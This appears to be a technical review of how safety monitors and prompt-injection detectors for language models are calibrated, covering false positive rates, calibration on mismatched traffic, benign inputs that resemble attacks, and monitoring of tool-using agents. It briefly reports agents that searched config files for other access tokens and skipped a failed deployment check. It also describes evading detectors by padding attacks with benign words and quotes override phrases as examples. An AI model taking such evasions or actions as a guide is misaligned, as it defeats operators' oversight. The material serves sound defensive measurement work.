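Reviewers need to read only the flagged items among the 770,000, because an item that the monitor didn't flag cannot be a false positive. There would be about 384 false flags, plus any correct ones. An operator with plenty of traffic can therefore measure a false positive rate of 0.05%, but a benchmark with a few thousand benign prompts is too small to do so.

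These figures assume independent items. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) shows how badly that assumption can fail. Xiao tested DonkeyRail, a guardrail that flags an agent's reply if it repeats too much of the records the agent has read, because the repetition may be an injected instruction copying itself onward. For each of two agents, Xiao set the threshold on 192 legitimate replies. The rule allowed up to three flags per agent, but neither agent's replies triggered any.

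The guardrail flagged 15 of 192 new legitimate replies (7.8%) from an agent built on GPT-6 Luna and 69 of 192 (35.9%) from one built on GPT-6.1 Sol. The calibration replies came from 24 request templates with eight records each, so they contained much less information than replies to 192 separate requests would have. The new replies came from 24 other templates and from records in a different format, but covered the same four kinds of task. Anyone who treated the zero flags on the 192 calibration replies as a test result would have concluded that the false positive rate was at most 1.6%.

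### Calibrating on one kind of text and deploying on another

A bigger calibration set does not help if it comes from the wrong kind of traffic. The most detailed study of this problem is *Beyond AUROC*, in which Tehabsim and colleagues tested five detectors on four open chat models. Besides MTK, which compares a prompt with stored examples, the detectors were:

- a linear probe, trained on MTK's stored examples;
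- GradSafe, which compares the gradients a prompt produces in the model with those of known safe and unsafe prompts;
- HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in the model's internal states;
- windowed perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't use the protected model's internal states.

The team set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 curated Dolly prompts, then measured the realized false positive rate on 500 real user prompts from ToxicChat.

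| Detector | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, some of the excess could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if chance were the only cause, the measured rate would be below about 9% in 95% of cases. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table are higher than that. Nineteen combinations exceeded 5% on WildChat, though HiddenDetect on Llama-3 barely did, at 5.2%.

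MTK and the linear probe both use reference data that includes Dolly prompts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no such data and still flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat prompts. Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat, and vice versa, than thresholds set on Dolly worked on either, but they still didn't transfer exactly.

Karne's results confirm that a monitor's flag rate can differ between datasets even when both contain real users' prompts. With thresholds that flagged 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts, all seven monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a similar sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the LMSYS sample flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

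The choice between these two reasonable calibration sets greatly affected detection. Karne had 344 harmful requests that the protected model refused when blunt but answered when worded more softly. WildGuard, an open classifier, missed 177 of them with its threshold set on WildChat and 258 with its threshold set on LMSYS.

Bista and colleagues note that a mismatch between calibration and deployment traffic can raise the FPR to at most α + ε, where α is the target FPR and ε is the total variation distance between the two kinds of traffic, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. But if α is 0.05%, an ε of 1% would allow an FPR 21 times the target, and an operator can rarely show that two kinds of traffic are even that similar.

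In their own test, the BERT monitor, calibrated to a 1% false positive rate on legitimate emails from the company Enron, had a rate of 2.1% on legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, another public collection. The Claude-based monitor stayed below 1% whether it was calibrated on Enron and tested on SpamAssassin or the reverse.

### Detection after recalibration

Much of the detection in the Dolly-calibrated tests came from flagging too much. Zhang and colleagues' MTK paper reports a true positive rate of 95% at a false positive rate of 5% on Llama-2. With a threshold set on Dolly, Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar true positive rate for the nanoGCG attack family, with MTK catching 39 of 42 prompts. With a threshold set on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, MTK caught 18 of the 42.

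The study covers twelve attack families: SAA, nanoGCG, Zulu, AutoDAN, DrAttack, IJP, JailJudge, PAIR, TAP and three versions of PAP. The next table shows MTK's AUROC and TPR for four of them after calibration on ToxicChat with a target FPR of 5%. The realized FPR was now close to the target, between 3.2% and 5.4%.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
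| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.935, 57.0% | 0.962, 74.2% | 0.943, 60.8% | 0.912, 55.4% |

In this table, an AUROC above 0.9 gives almost no information about the TPR. MTK caught every SAA prompt on Mistral and almost none on Llama-3, so performance on one model doesn't predict performance on another. The 100% on Mistral also partly reflects a lucky setup, since the median across 50 random seeds, which change the stored examples among other things, was 30.3%. The seeds in MTK's public release gave the highest average AUROC of 50 runs on three of the models and the second highest on Llama-2. A single published configuration can therefore look better than a typical one, though Tehabsim and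 colleagues draw no conclusion about why these seeds did so well.

The SAA prompts all contained the same underlying request, so the team built 850 new ones with different requests. MTK still detected only 0.7% of them on Llama-3, 1.8% on Vicuna and 11.2% on Llama-2. When the team removed the attack's suffix, leaving only the harmful requests, detection rose to 96.9% on Llama-3 and 93.5% on Llama-2.

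The other detectors had similar gaps. Excluding windowed perplexity, in 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, the detector caught less than 20% of some attack family of at least 50 prompts despite an AUROC of at least 0.85. Without SAA, the number is still nine.

A different threshold can help when attacks score just below the current one, but it cannot fix a bad ranking. HiddenDetect, for example, had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama-3, so it scored nearly all of those attacks below ordinary prompts.

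At a 1% target, detection fell much further. The best internal detector, the linear probe on Llama-3, caught an average of 41.6% of attacks across the twelve families. MTK on the same model had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962, but its average TPR was 17.4%. Windowed perplexity still caught every SAA prompt on three of the models, but it caught at most 17.1% of attacks on average, so it is more useful alongside the internal detectors than in place of them.

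The 1% results are also less certain than the 5% results. The test set had 500 benign prompts, so each false flag changes the measured FPR by 0.2 percentage points. The internal detectors' realized rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%.

### Changing the reference data

An obvious response to a missed attack family is to add examples of it to the reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA. As a control, they replaced the same number with ordinary malicious prompts. They refitted the detector and set a new threshold each time, then averaged the results over three versions of the stored examples.

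| Model | SAA detected: original, control, SAA-like | Other families detected: original, control, SAA-like |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0%, 0.0%, 70.6% | 61.0%, 55.5%, 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2%, 0.2%, 100% | 78.5%, 78.9%, 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8%, 35.7%, 32.4% | 47.2%, 41.7%, 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1%, 0.9%, 100% | 56.3%, 55.9%, 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new examples solved the SAA problem and reduced detection of the other eleven families by about six or seven points. On Llama-2, the loss on other families was no larger than in the control. On Mistral, the new examples slightly reduced detection of SAA and ruined detection of all the other families. An operator who patches such a detector therefore has to retest it on every family, not only the one that prompted the patch.

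Small defects in the reference data also affect results. On Llama-2, three badly formatted malicious examples often ranked near SAA prompts, and SAA's AUROC rose as the stored set included more of them. They mainly affected the ranking, not the low TPR at the 5% target.

The study tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and its attackers used published prompts without adapting them to the detectors. Neither ToxicChat nor WildChat represents every product. The team adapted GradSafe for three of the models and HiddenDetect for all four, so the results are not a ranking of the detectors. MTK's released code lacks the step that sets a threshold, so the team had to approximate it.

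The TPRs measure the share of attack prompts caught, not the harmful answers prevented. Tehabsim and colleagues avoided automated judgments of harm because, of 40 answers that one such judge marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. This does little to weaken the calibration finding, which depends only on benign prompts.

### Refusal rates in Anthropic's traffic

Anthropic's results show a mismatch in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues report how often four versions of the company's weapons safeguard refused production queries.

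| Version | Model it protected | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads whole exchanges | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% |
| First two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% |
| Final version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% |

The researchers set the thresholds for the first two versions to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. For the first version with two stages, they calibrated only the second stage to flag 0.1%. These three versions refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic, below the 0.1% target.

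Dolly prompts are tamer than what real users send, so a threshold set on Dolly is too low for real traffic. WildChat may have the opposite bias for this monitor. It includes people testing a free chatbot's limits, whereas much of Anthropic's traffic probably has nothing to do with weapons or the sciences behind them. Cunningham and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it is right, the threshold is too high, so the operator refuses fewer harmless queries than planned but misses some attacks that a lower threshold would catch.

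The four rates do not show which version makes the fewest mistakes, because users of different models send different queries. The measurement periods are also unclear. The paper attributes the final version's 0.05% to a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, but the caption to its comparison of all four versions refers to the first week after deployment. The paper gives no query counts, so readers can't calculate margins of error.

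Shadow deployment is still the best available check before launch. It tests the monitor on current live traffic, and mistakes don't affect users. Its main limitation is that nobody reacts to the monitor. Once flags lead to refusals, a user with a harmless question may rephrase it several times and trigger several flags, and an attacker may learn which wordings get through. The operator should therefore measure the false positive rate again after launch.

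### Comparing 0.38% with 0.05%

Cunningham and colleagues describe their 0.05% as much lower than the 0.38% of the first published version, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's post about the new system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls the difference an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports the 0.38%, which is the difference between the refusal rates with and without the classifiers. It therefore excludes queries the model would have refused anyway. The 0.05% is the share of queries that the monitor flagged, so in this respect the older 0.38% figure uses the more lenient measure.

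The older figure is also a rate per conversation, while the newer one is a rate per query. A conversation with several queries has several chances to be flagged by mistake. If conversations averaged five queries and flags were independent, a rate of 0.073% per query would be about 0.36% per conversation. The difference in units could therefore explain most of the gap between 0.38% and the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own last-generation system.

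The thresholds also differed. Sharma and colleagues chose those that caught the most jailbreaks while adding at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations, and they allowed an FPR of up to 5% on single-turn WildChat queries. Cunningham and colleagues set their last-generation system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In addition, the 2025 classifiers covered only chemical weapons, while the later ones also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

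The 0.38% amounts to only about 19 conversations, and Anthropic said in its post announcing the 2025 paper that the increase was not statistically significant. The fairer comparison is with the 0.073% from the later paper, which makes the final version's refusal rate about a third lower, not 87% lower. Even this comparison involves users of two different models.

### What a labeled audit adds

Calling 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries also treats a flag rate as a false positive rate (FPR). Some of the flagged queries may have been requests for help with weapons, so the FPR could be anywhere from zero to 0.05%.

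To find out, reviewers can label a random sample of the flagged items. When harmful items are rare,

FPR ≈ flag rate × (1 − precision),

with precision estimated from the sample. Suppose a service handles 10 million queries and the monitor flags 5,000 of them, or 0.05%. Reviewers read 400 of the flags and find that 100 are harmful, a precision of 25%. The FPR is then about 0.0375%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.035% to 0.040%.

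Disagreement about labels may affect the estimate more than sample size does. If reviewers cannot agree on a tenth of the flags, the estimate could change by 0.005 percentage points, which is more than the sampling error in either direction. In that case, a clear policy would improve the estimate more than another few hundred labels would.

Labels also matter when the threshold comes from the operator's own traffic. Suppose attacks make up 0.2% of an unlabeled calibration set because of a recent campaign, and every attack scores higher than every benign item. A threshold that flags the top 0.1% of the set will then miss half of the attacks. The FPR will be zero, so an operator who looks only at false positives will see nothing wrong. The operator can prevent this by reading the highest-scoring calibration items and removing the harmful ones before setting the threshold.

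An audit can also show which users get the false flags. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. The protected model refused 3.6% on its own, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals the researchers had measured on general traffic. An operator can estimate such rates for its own users if it sorts a sample of flags by subject and knows each subject's share of traffic.

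Reviewers who read only flagged items miss the harmful items that scored below the threshold. They can find some of these by also reading a sample from just below it. If many items in the sample are harmful, a slightly lower threshold would catch more attacks, and the benign items show how many extra false flags it would cause. The sample would still miss attacks with very low scores, like most of the SAA prompts that HiddenDetect ranked below ordinary text.

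## Testing on benign inputs that resemble attacks

A monitor can have a low FPR on real traffic and still flag a large share of hard negatives, because hard negatives are usually rare. Suppose an assistant summarizes a security newsletter, and one article explains that attackers plant the phrase "ignore previous instructions" in web pages. An injection detector may flag the article even though it is benign, since it discusses the phrase without telling the model to do anything.

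In *PIDS-Bench*, a detector fine-tuned from DeBERTa flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts but 31.4% of benign prompts from public collections about security and related subjects. If prompts like these made up 1% of a service's benign traffic, the overall FPR would be only 1.5%.

### How a detector comes to react to words

Suppose 30% of the attacks in a training set contain the word "ignore", but only 0.1% of the benign examples do. If half of the examples are attacks, 99.7% of the examples with that word are attacks. A detector that gives the word a large weight will make few errors in training or on a test set from the same sources. In deployment, perhaps 1 item in 10,000 is an attack. If the word appears in the same share of attacks and of benign items as before, only about 3% of the items that contain it are attacks.

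Real training sets teach detectors to associate certain words with attacks. The simplest detector in *PIDS-Bench* is a logistic regression on words and word pairs, so its weights are easy to read. "Disregard", "instructions", "system" and "hidden" count heavily toward an attack. The detector gave an attack probability of 0.72 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky, and 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attackers.

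The evidence about neural detectors is less direct. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) examined how ProtectAI v2 processes a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. The detector's attention fell mostly on "ignore", and it classified the question as an injection. However, attention weights don't reliably show what caused a verdict, and *PIDS-Bench* only hypothesizes that its neural detectors rely on words.

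### NotInject and its trigger words

To measure the problem, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks.

1. They ranked the words in a collection of attacks and in a collection of benign prompts by frequency. For each word w, they computed Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w), where R_b is its rank in the benign prompts and R_m its rank in the attacks. A word that ranks 5,000th in benign prompts and 50th in attacks has a difference of 4,950, which makes it a strong candidate.

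2. GPT-4o-mini filtered the candidates. Three people with security expertise then rated how often each remaining word appears in attacks, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept words with an average above 3. This left 113 trigger words.

3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. The model and then human reviewers checked that the sentences were harmless.

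The table shows the share of sentences that each detector flagged in 2024. The last column shows each detector's average detection rate on two sets of real injections.

| Detector | One trigger | Two | Three | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 92.9% | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 23.9% | 52.2% | 54.0% | 48.6% |
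| Lakera Guard | 9.7% | 7.1% | 20.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 4.4% | 14.2% | 21.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard (Li and Liu) | 8.8% | 10.6% | 18.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 28.3% |

Li and Liu compare these results with random guessing, which would flag half of the sentences. This is a poor baseline because every sentence in NotInject is benign, so a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3, which looks for harmful content in general, comes close to a perfect score, but it missed most of the injections.

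PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops also flagged most ordinary benign prompts, so trigger words were not their main problem. Trigger words better explain the errors of ProtectAI v2, whose false positive rate more than doubled between sentences with one trigger word and those with three. But some of this increase may come from a change in topic. Everyday questions make up 58 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and only 19 of those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41.

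Detectors still differ widely on the same set in 2026. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Reconstructed* that Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian flagged more of the sentences when they contained more triggers, while their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. All four are mainly filters for harmful content, so a low rate here does not show that they could catch an injection.

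*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* reports both false positives on NotInject's benign sentences and detection rates on 1,272 injections that tell agents to take unauthorized actions. GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to give the probability of an attack, flagged 1.5% of the benign sentences and caught 75% of the injections. Five published detectors, including ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.9% to 3.8% of the benign sentences and caught none of the injections when their thresholds were set to keep false positives on NotInject low.

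### Harmless requests inside an application

NotInject's sentences aren't tied to an application, but a travel or shopping assistant receives requests with a recognizable subject and form. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) therefore built test prompts for six applications: shopping, Covid-19 questions, films, stocks, travel and Python programming.

Each attack starts with a normal request for the application, followed by a phrase that turns the model away from that request and then the malicious instruction. The benign prompts have the same three-part structure, but the middle part contains trigger words from NotInject and the last part is a harmless follow-up. GPT-4o wrote most of the text.

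| Detector | Benign prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 24% (Python) to 100% (four applications) | 100% |
| Deepset | 17% (travel) to 100% (Python) | 99% to 100% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 27% (Python) to 82% (travel) | 69% to 85% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 3% (Python) to 13% (Covid-19) | 84% to 93% |

Deepset performed worst on Python and best on travel, while ProtectAI v2 showed the opposite pattern. The operator of a travel assistant could not have predicted either result from an average over applications.

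Two other results in the paper look like mistakes, and neither is safe to use. InjecGuard has error rates of at least 98% on both attacks and benign prompts in five of the six applications, as a good detector would if its output labels were swapped. Fmops flags nothing, although it flagged about 94% of NotInject.

The benign prompts are also odd. In one, a user asks how Python functions work, adds "once that's obeyed", and asks for a demonstration. Few people write like this, so a detector that flags the prompt might still handle real Python questions well.

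### Security questions from public collections

*PIDS-Bench* includes 872 benign prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAssistant and Dolly. Its researchers selected them by subject, such as security, system prompts or the behavior of models. Selecting prompts that a detector had already flagged would have exaggerated that detector's false positive rate. The researchers also wrote 600 prompts in eight groups, including attack analysis, technical documentation and harmless role-play.

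Two researchers checked the labels on a sample of 200 prompts from both sources. The first judged 197 to be benign, and the second, who had not seen those judgments, agreed on all but one of the 200. Mislabeled attacks therefore cannot explain false positive rates of 30% or more.

| Detector | Ordinary benign | Public, security-related | Written by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
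| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Logistic regression on words | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | not given | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | not given | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| PromptGuard 2 | not given | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | not given | 23.7% | 9.7% |

Prompts written for a test can thus mislead in either direction. They overstate ProtectAI v2's errors on the public prompts by a factor of five and understate Llama Guard's by more than half. PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard look better than most of the others, but each caught fewer than half of the injections in the ordinary test set.

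Even among public prompts, the fine-tuned DeBERTa flagged 4.7% of the security-related prompts from Dolly and 37.0% of those from LMSYS, which come from real chatbot users. Phrasing matters as well as individual words, since the same detector flagged 59% of public prompts with phrases such as "act as a" or "run the following script", and 25% of the rest. NotInject's lists of single words cannot isolate the effect of phrasing.

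Some hard negatives would be difficult to foresee. *PIDS-Bench* also tested 250 benign texts from the European Court of Human Rights, which were not chosen to resemble attacks. The logistic regression flagged 25% of them but none of 250 medical texts.

### Moving the threshold or retraining

Many hard negatives score as high as real attacks, so the operator can't remove these false positives by raising the threshold a little. In one training run of the fine-tuned DeBERTa, 32% of the hard negatives had an attack probability of at least 0.9 and 63% had at most 0.1, with few in between. *PIDS-Bench* tried every threshold that kept the detector's F1 on the ordinary test set at 0.95 or higher, and the lowest FPR on the public prompts was 22.6%.

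The email-agent researchers had the same difficulty. When they raised a detector's threshold until it flagged about 5% of the benign inputs in NotInject, it caught only 36.9% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in documents and emails.

Retraining works better, at least on the benchmark. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* reports that its detector flagged 65.2% of NotInject. After the researchers added NotInject sentences to the training data, the detector flagged 0.6%, and its F1 on BIPIA fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. However, the same model wrote both the added sentences and the test sentences, using the same list of trigger words, so the lower rate may show that the detector has learned what a NotInject sentence looks like.

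Li and Liu tried to avoid this by not training on NotInject. They gave a trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the detector flagged must have acquired a false association. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 benign sentences using the flagged tokens, and they retrained the detector from scratch. Its FPR on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while detection rose from 76.0% to 77.4%.

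But the new training sentences came from the same model and prompt as NotInject, and each again contained one to three trigger words. On hard negatives from a separate benchmark, Lakera's PINT, the false positive rate fell only from about 12% to 9%.

With 500 new sentences, the detector flagged 25.4% of NotInject and caught 80.6% of attacks; with 2,000, it flagged 7.4% and caught 71.1%. Too many harmless examples of suspicious words can evidently teach a detector to overlook those words in attacks. Conversely, when Li and Liu added 435 synthetic attacks in formats such as emails and CSV files, the FPR on NotInject rose from 24.8% to 35.7%.

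*PIDS-Bench* has the clearest evidence that a detector can learn to do well on a benchmark without learning to tell attacks from benign prompts that resemble them. Its researchers added 419 hard negatives to the training data, similar to the 600 they had written for the test. The fine-tuned DeBERTa's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the written test prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts, a difference within chance. Adding 100, 200 or 300 hard negatives instead did no better on the public prompts. The researchers did not try training on public security-related prompts, which might have worked.

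Kholkar and Ahuja also retrained a detector on prompts like those in their test. In the three applications they tried, it caught nearly every attack and flagged at most 2.1% of benign prompts. But it flagged 21% of the prompts in NotInject, even though its benign training prompts contained NotInject's trigger words.

A detector can also learn to associate some words with benign text. In the email-agent tests, an attacker who knew the detector's weights could hide more attacks by repeating words such as "please", "creative" and "design". An operator who retrains on hard negatives should therefore retest detection, including on attacks padded with words from the new examples.

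### Filters for harmful requests

Misuse filters make similar errors. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen et al., 2025) compared six filters on 417 harmful requests and 417 benign ones on the same topics, without jailbreaks.

| Filter | Benign requests flagged | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 5% | 77% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 96% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 47% |
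| GradSafe | 12% | 97% |
| OpenAI o3, prompted | 14% | 99% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

The false positives most often concerned physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content. They included requests for a tutorial on how bomb technology has developed, a poem about the Holocaust and the Nazi party, and an account of how the Columbine school shooters planned their attack.

Some of the other "benign" labels are debatable. One request labeled benign asked for instructions for remotely accessing an ATM, and another asked for a Twitter thread on the most common methods of suicide. Many operators would forbid both, so a filter that flagged them would be correct under those operators' policies. An operator that borrows a set of hard negatives therefore has to relabel it under its own policy before using it.

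Over-refusal sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench test for the same errors. Another set, PHTest, includes a question about how to kill a mosquito. Lek and colleagues tested current guards on PHTest and XSTest. They report F1 for XSTest, which also contains unsafe prompts.

| Guard | PHTest prompts flagged | F1 on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 0.83 |
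| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 0.91 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0% | 0.95 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 26.7% | 0.85 |

WildGuard has the best F1 on XSTest but flags nearly a quarter of the prompts in PHTest, so a good result on one over-refusal set doesn't guarantee a good result on another. ShieldGemma flags very little of PHTest, but its low F1 suggests it flags too few prompts overall. On OR-Bench, the best supervised model in the tests of T3 described earlier flagged 14.8% of harmless prompts.

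Lek and colleagues trace some of these errors to the way guards learn. Most guards learn to predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", and one suspicious phrase can determine the prediction. They showed several guards an XSTest prompt about a fictional person's credit card details, a few words at a time. The guards' estimates jumped when "credit card details" appeared, and moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse the verdict.

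LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the whole text x would be as an unsafe prompt and as a safe one:

s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe).

The guard flags a text if its score, s(x), is above zero. Every word contributes to the score, so a single phrase has less influence, and the guard's estimates rose more gradually over the course of each prompt. It still flags one in eight PHTest prompts.

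A filter can react to the form of a request as well as its words. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a comparison of filters tested in early 2025, found that most of the specialized products flagged any question inside a known jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. They often failed to flag direct questions about how to build a bomb. The benchmark's overall score gives half of its weight to false positives but counts only benign prompts without a template, so a filter loses no points for flagging the hot chocolate request.

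### Reporting both rates

An operator should report the FPR on hard negatives beside the FPR on ordinary benign items, and weight the two by their shares of benign traffic, as with any other strata. For the fine-tuned DeBERTa in *PIDS-Bench*, with 1.2% on ordinary prompts and 31.4% on the public security-related ones, this gives:

| Hard negatives as a share of benign traffic | Overall FPR | Share of false positives that are hard negatives |
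|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 2% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 57% |
| 20% | 7.3% | 86% |

A general chatbot might belong in the first row and a security company's help desk in the last. Even rare hard negatives can cause a large share of false positives if the monitor is accurate on other benign traffic. With an FPR of 0.05% on ordinary items and 31.4% on hard negatives, hard negatives making up 0.1% of benign traffic would account for nearly 40% of all false positives.

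To estimate the share of hard negatives, the operator needs a rule it can apply to its own traffic, such as a subject filter like the one in *PIDS-Bench*. The share and the FPR must refer to the same kind of item. For example, multiplying the share of all security questions in the traffic by an FPR from NotInject would be wrong, because few security questions look like NotInject sentences. The same filter can supply real hard negatives for the test, with experts labeling them as they did for the short security questions used by Google's team. User complaints can point to kinds of hard negatives that the filter misses.

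The estimated share of hard negatives has a margin of error. If reviewers read 1,000 random benign items and find 10 hard negatives, the estimated share is 1%, with a 95% range of about 0.5% to 1.8%. For the fine-tuned DeBERTa, that puts the overall FPR between 1.4% and 1.8%, before counting uncertainty in the two rates.

A random sample of the operator's traffic already contains hard negatives (benign inputs that resemble attacks) in the right proportion, so adding a separate term for them to the sample's false positive rate would count them twice. Testing hard negatives separately is still useful, because a random sample usually contains too few to measure their false positive rate reliably.

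Which monitor is better can also depend on the weighting. Suppose two monitors catch the same share of attacks. Monitor A flags 0.05% of ordinary items and 10% of hard negatives, while monitor B flags 0.2% of ordinary items and 2% of hard negatives. Monitor A has the lower overall FPR only if hard negatives make up less than about 1.8% of benign traffic.

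## Describing normal behavior for agents that use tools

A reviewer can label a question about the phrase "ignore previous instructions" by reading a single text, but to label an agent's work, the reviewer has to read a sequence of tool calls, with their arguments and results, and compare them with what the user asked for.

Many sequences of tool calls can complete the same task. An agent that looks up five colleagues' calendars can do so in 120 orders, all equally good.

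Legitimate work also includes failures, so a profile of normal behavior has to cover how the agent responds to them. Retrying after a login error is normal. But in one incident that Anthropic adapted from its log, the agent responded to a login error by searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skipped the check. A profile that allowed all retries would also allow this rerun.

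Some legitimate commands look like an attacker's. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic agent runs, includes hard negatives such as a request from the IT department to change a password and a colleague's request to forward a report to the company's own audit address. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector that raised 14 false alarms on runs of this kind, including routine security patches, cleanup commands, log inspection, and browsing that opened an outside website and collected its links. The detector gave 12 of the 14 an attack probability above 0.99, so a slightly higher threshold would not have helped.

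False positives also add up over the course of a task. Liu found that the injection detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of the benign tool outputs in one agent benchmark, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks. Even at a 0.4% FPR, Claude Code's monitor would interrupt about 18% of sessions with 50 checked commands, if errors were independent.

### One calendar task, three traces

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's meeting with Priya to Friday afternoon and email her the new time. The table shows three possible traces (records of the agent's tool calls).

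| Call | Direct route (benign) | Route with errors (benign) | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the meeting | Find the meeting: no result | Find the meeting |
| 2 | Check Friday's free times | Find the meeting by Priya's surname | Check Friday's free times |
| 3 | Move the meeting to 2 p.m. | Move the meeting to 2 p.m.: slot taken | Move the meeting to 2 p.m. |
| 4 | Email Priya | Check Friday's free times | Email Priya and copy in a stranger |
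| 5 | | Move the meeting to 3 p.m. | |
| 6 | | Email Priya | |

A monitor that had learned the direct route and compared only the order of the tools would flag the benign route that includes errors and pass the deviation. To catch the deviation, it has to compare the email's recipients with the request. That is easy here because the user named one person. It would be harder if the user had asked the agent to tell everyone on the project, because an outside address might belong to a contractor.

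Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, measured how often a suspicious sequence occurs in benign work. In the attack, someone plants false information in an agent's memory, and the agent later retrieves it and sends an email. Benign agents also retrieve information before sending emails. Across 4,160 benign sessions with 13 models, a rule that flagged this sequence had a false positive rate of 24.7% to 57.6%, depending on the model. In another test, a rule that flagged emails to outside recipients caught all 129 legitimate external business emails, and a rule that required both signs still flagged 45%.

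Anthropic's experience with Claude Code also suggests that a profile has to include the user's request. The company tried a version of its monitor that read only the agent's tool calls. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The released version also reads the user's messages.

### How TraceAegis learns a workflow

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses four steps to build a profile of normal behavior from past traces. It is designed to avoid treating every new order of calls as suspicious. One of its two test agents reads a patient's description of symptoms, recommends hospital departments and fetches each department's checklist for a visit.

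1. A gateway between the agent and its tools records each call, its arguments, the response and the order of the calls. The system doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

2. An algorithm assigns each tool a level in the workflow. The tool that lists valid symptoms comes first and the one that recommends departments comes next. The orthopedics and psychiatry checklists can come in either order, so they share a level.

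3. The system splits each trace into short paths called execution units. A visit to orthopedics and psychiatry becomes two units, each with the same opening steps and a single department.

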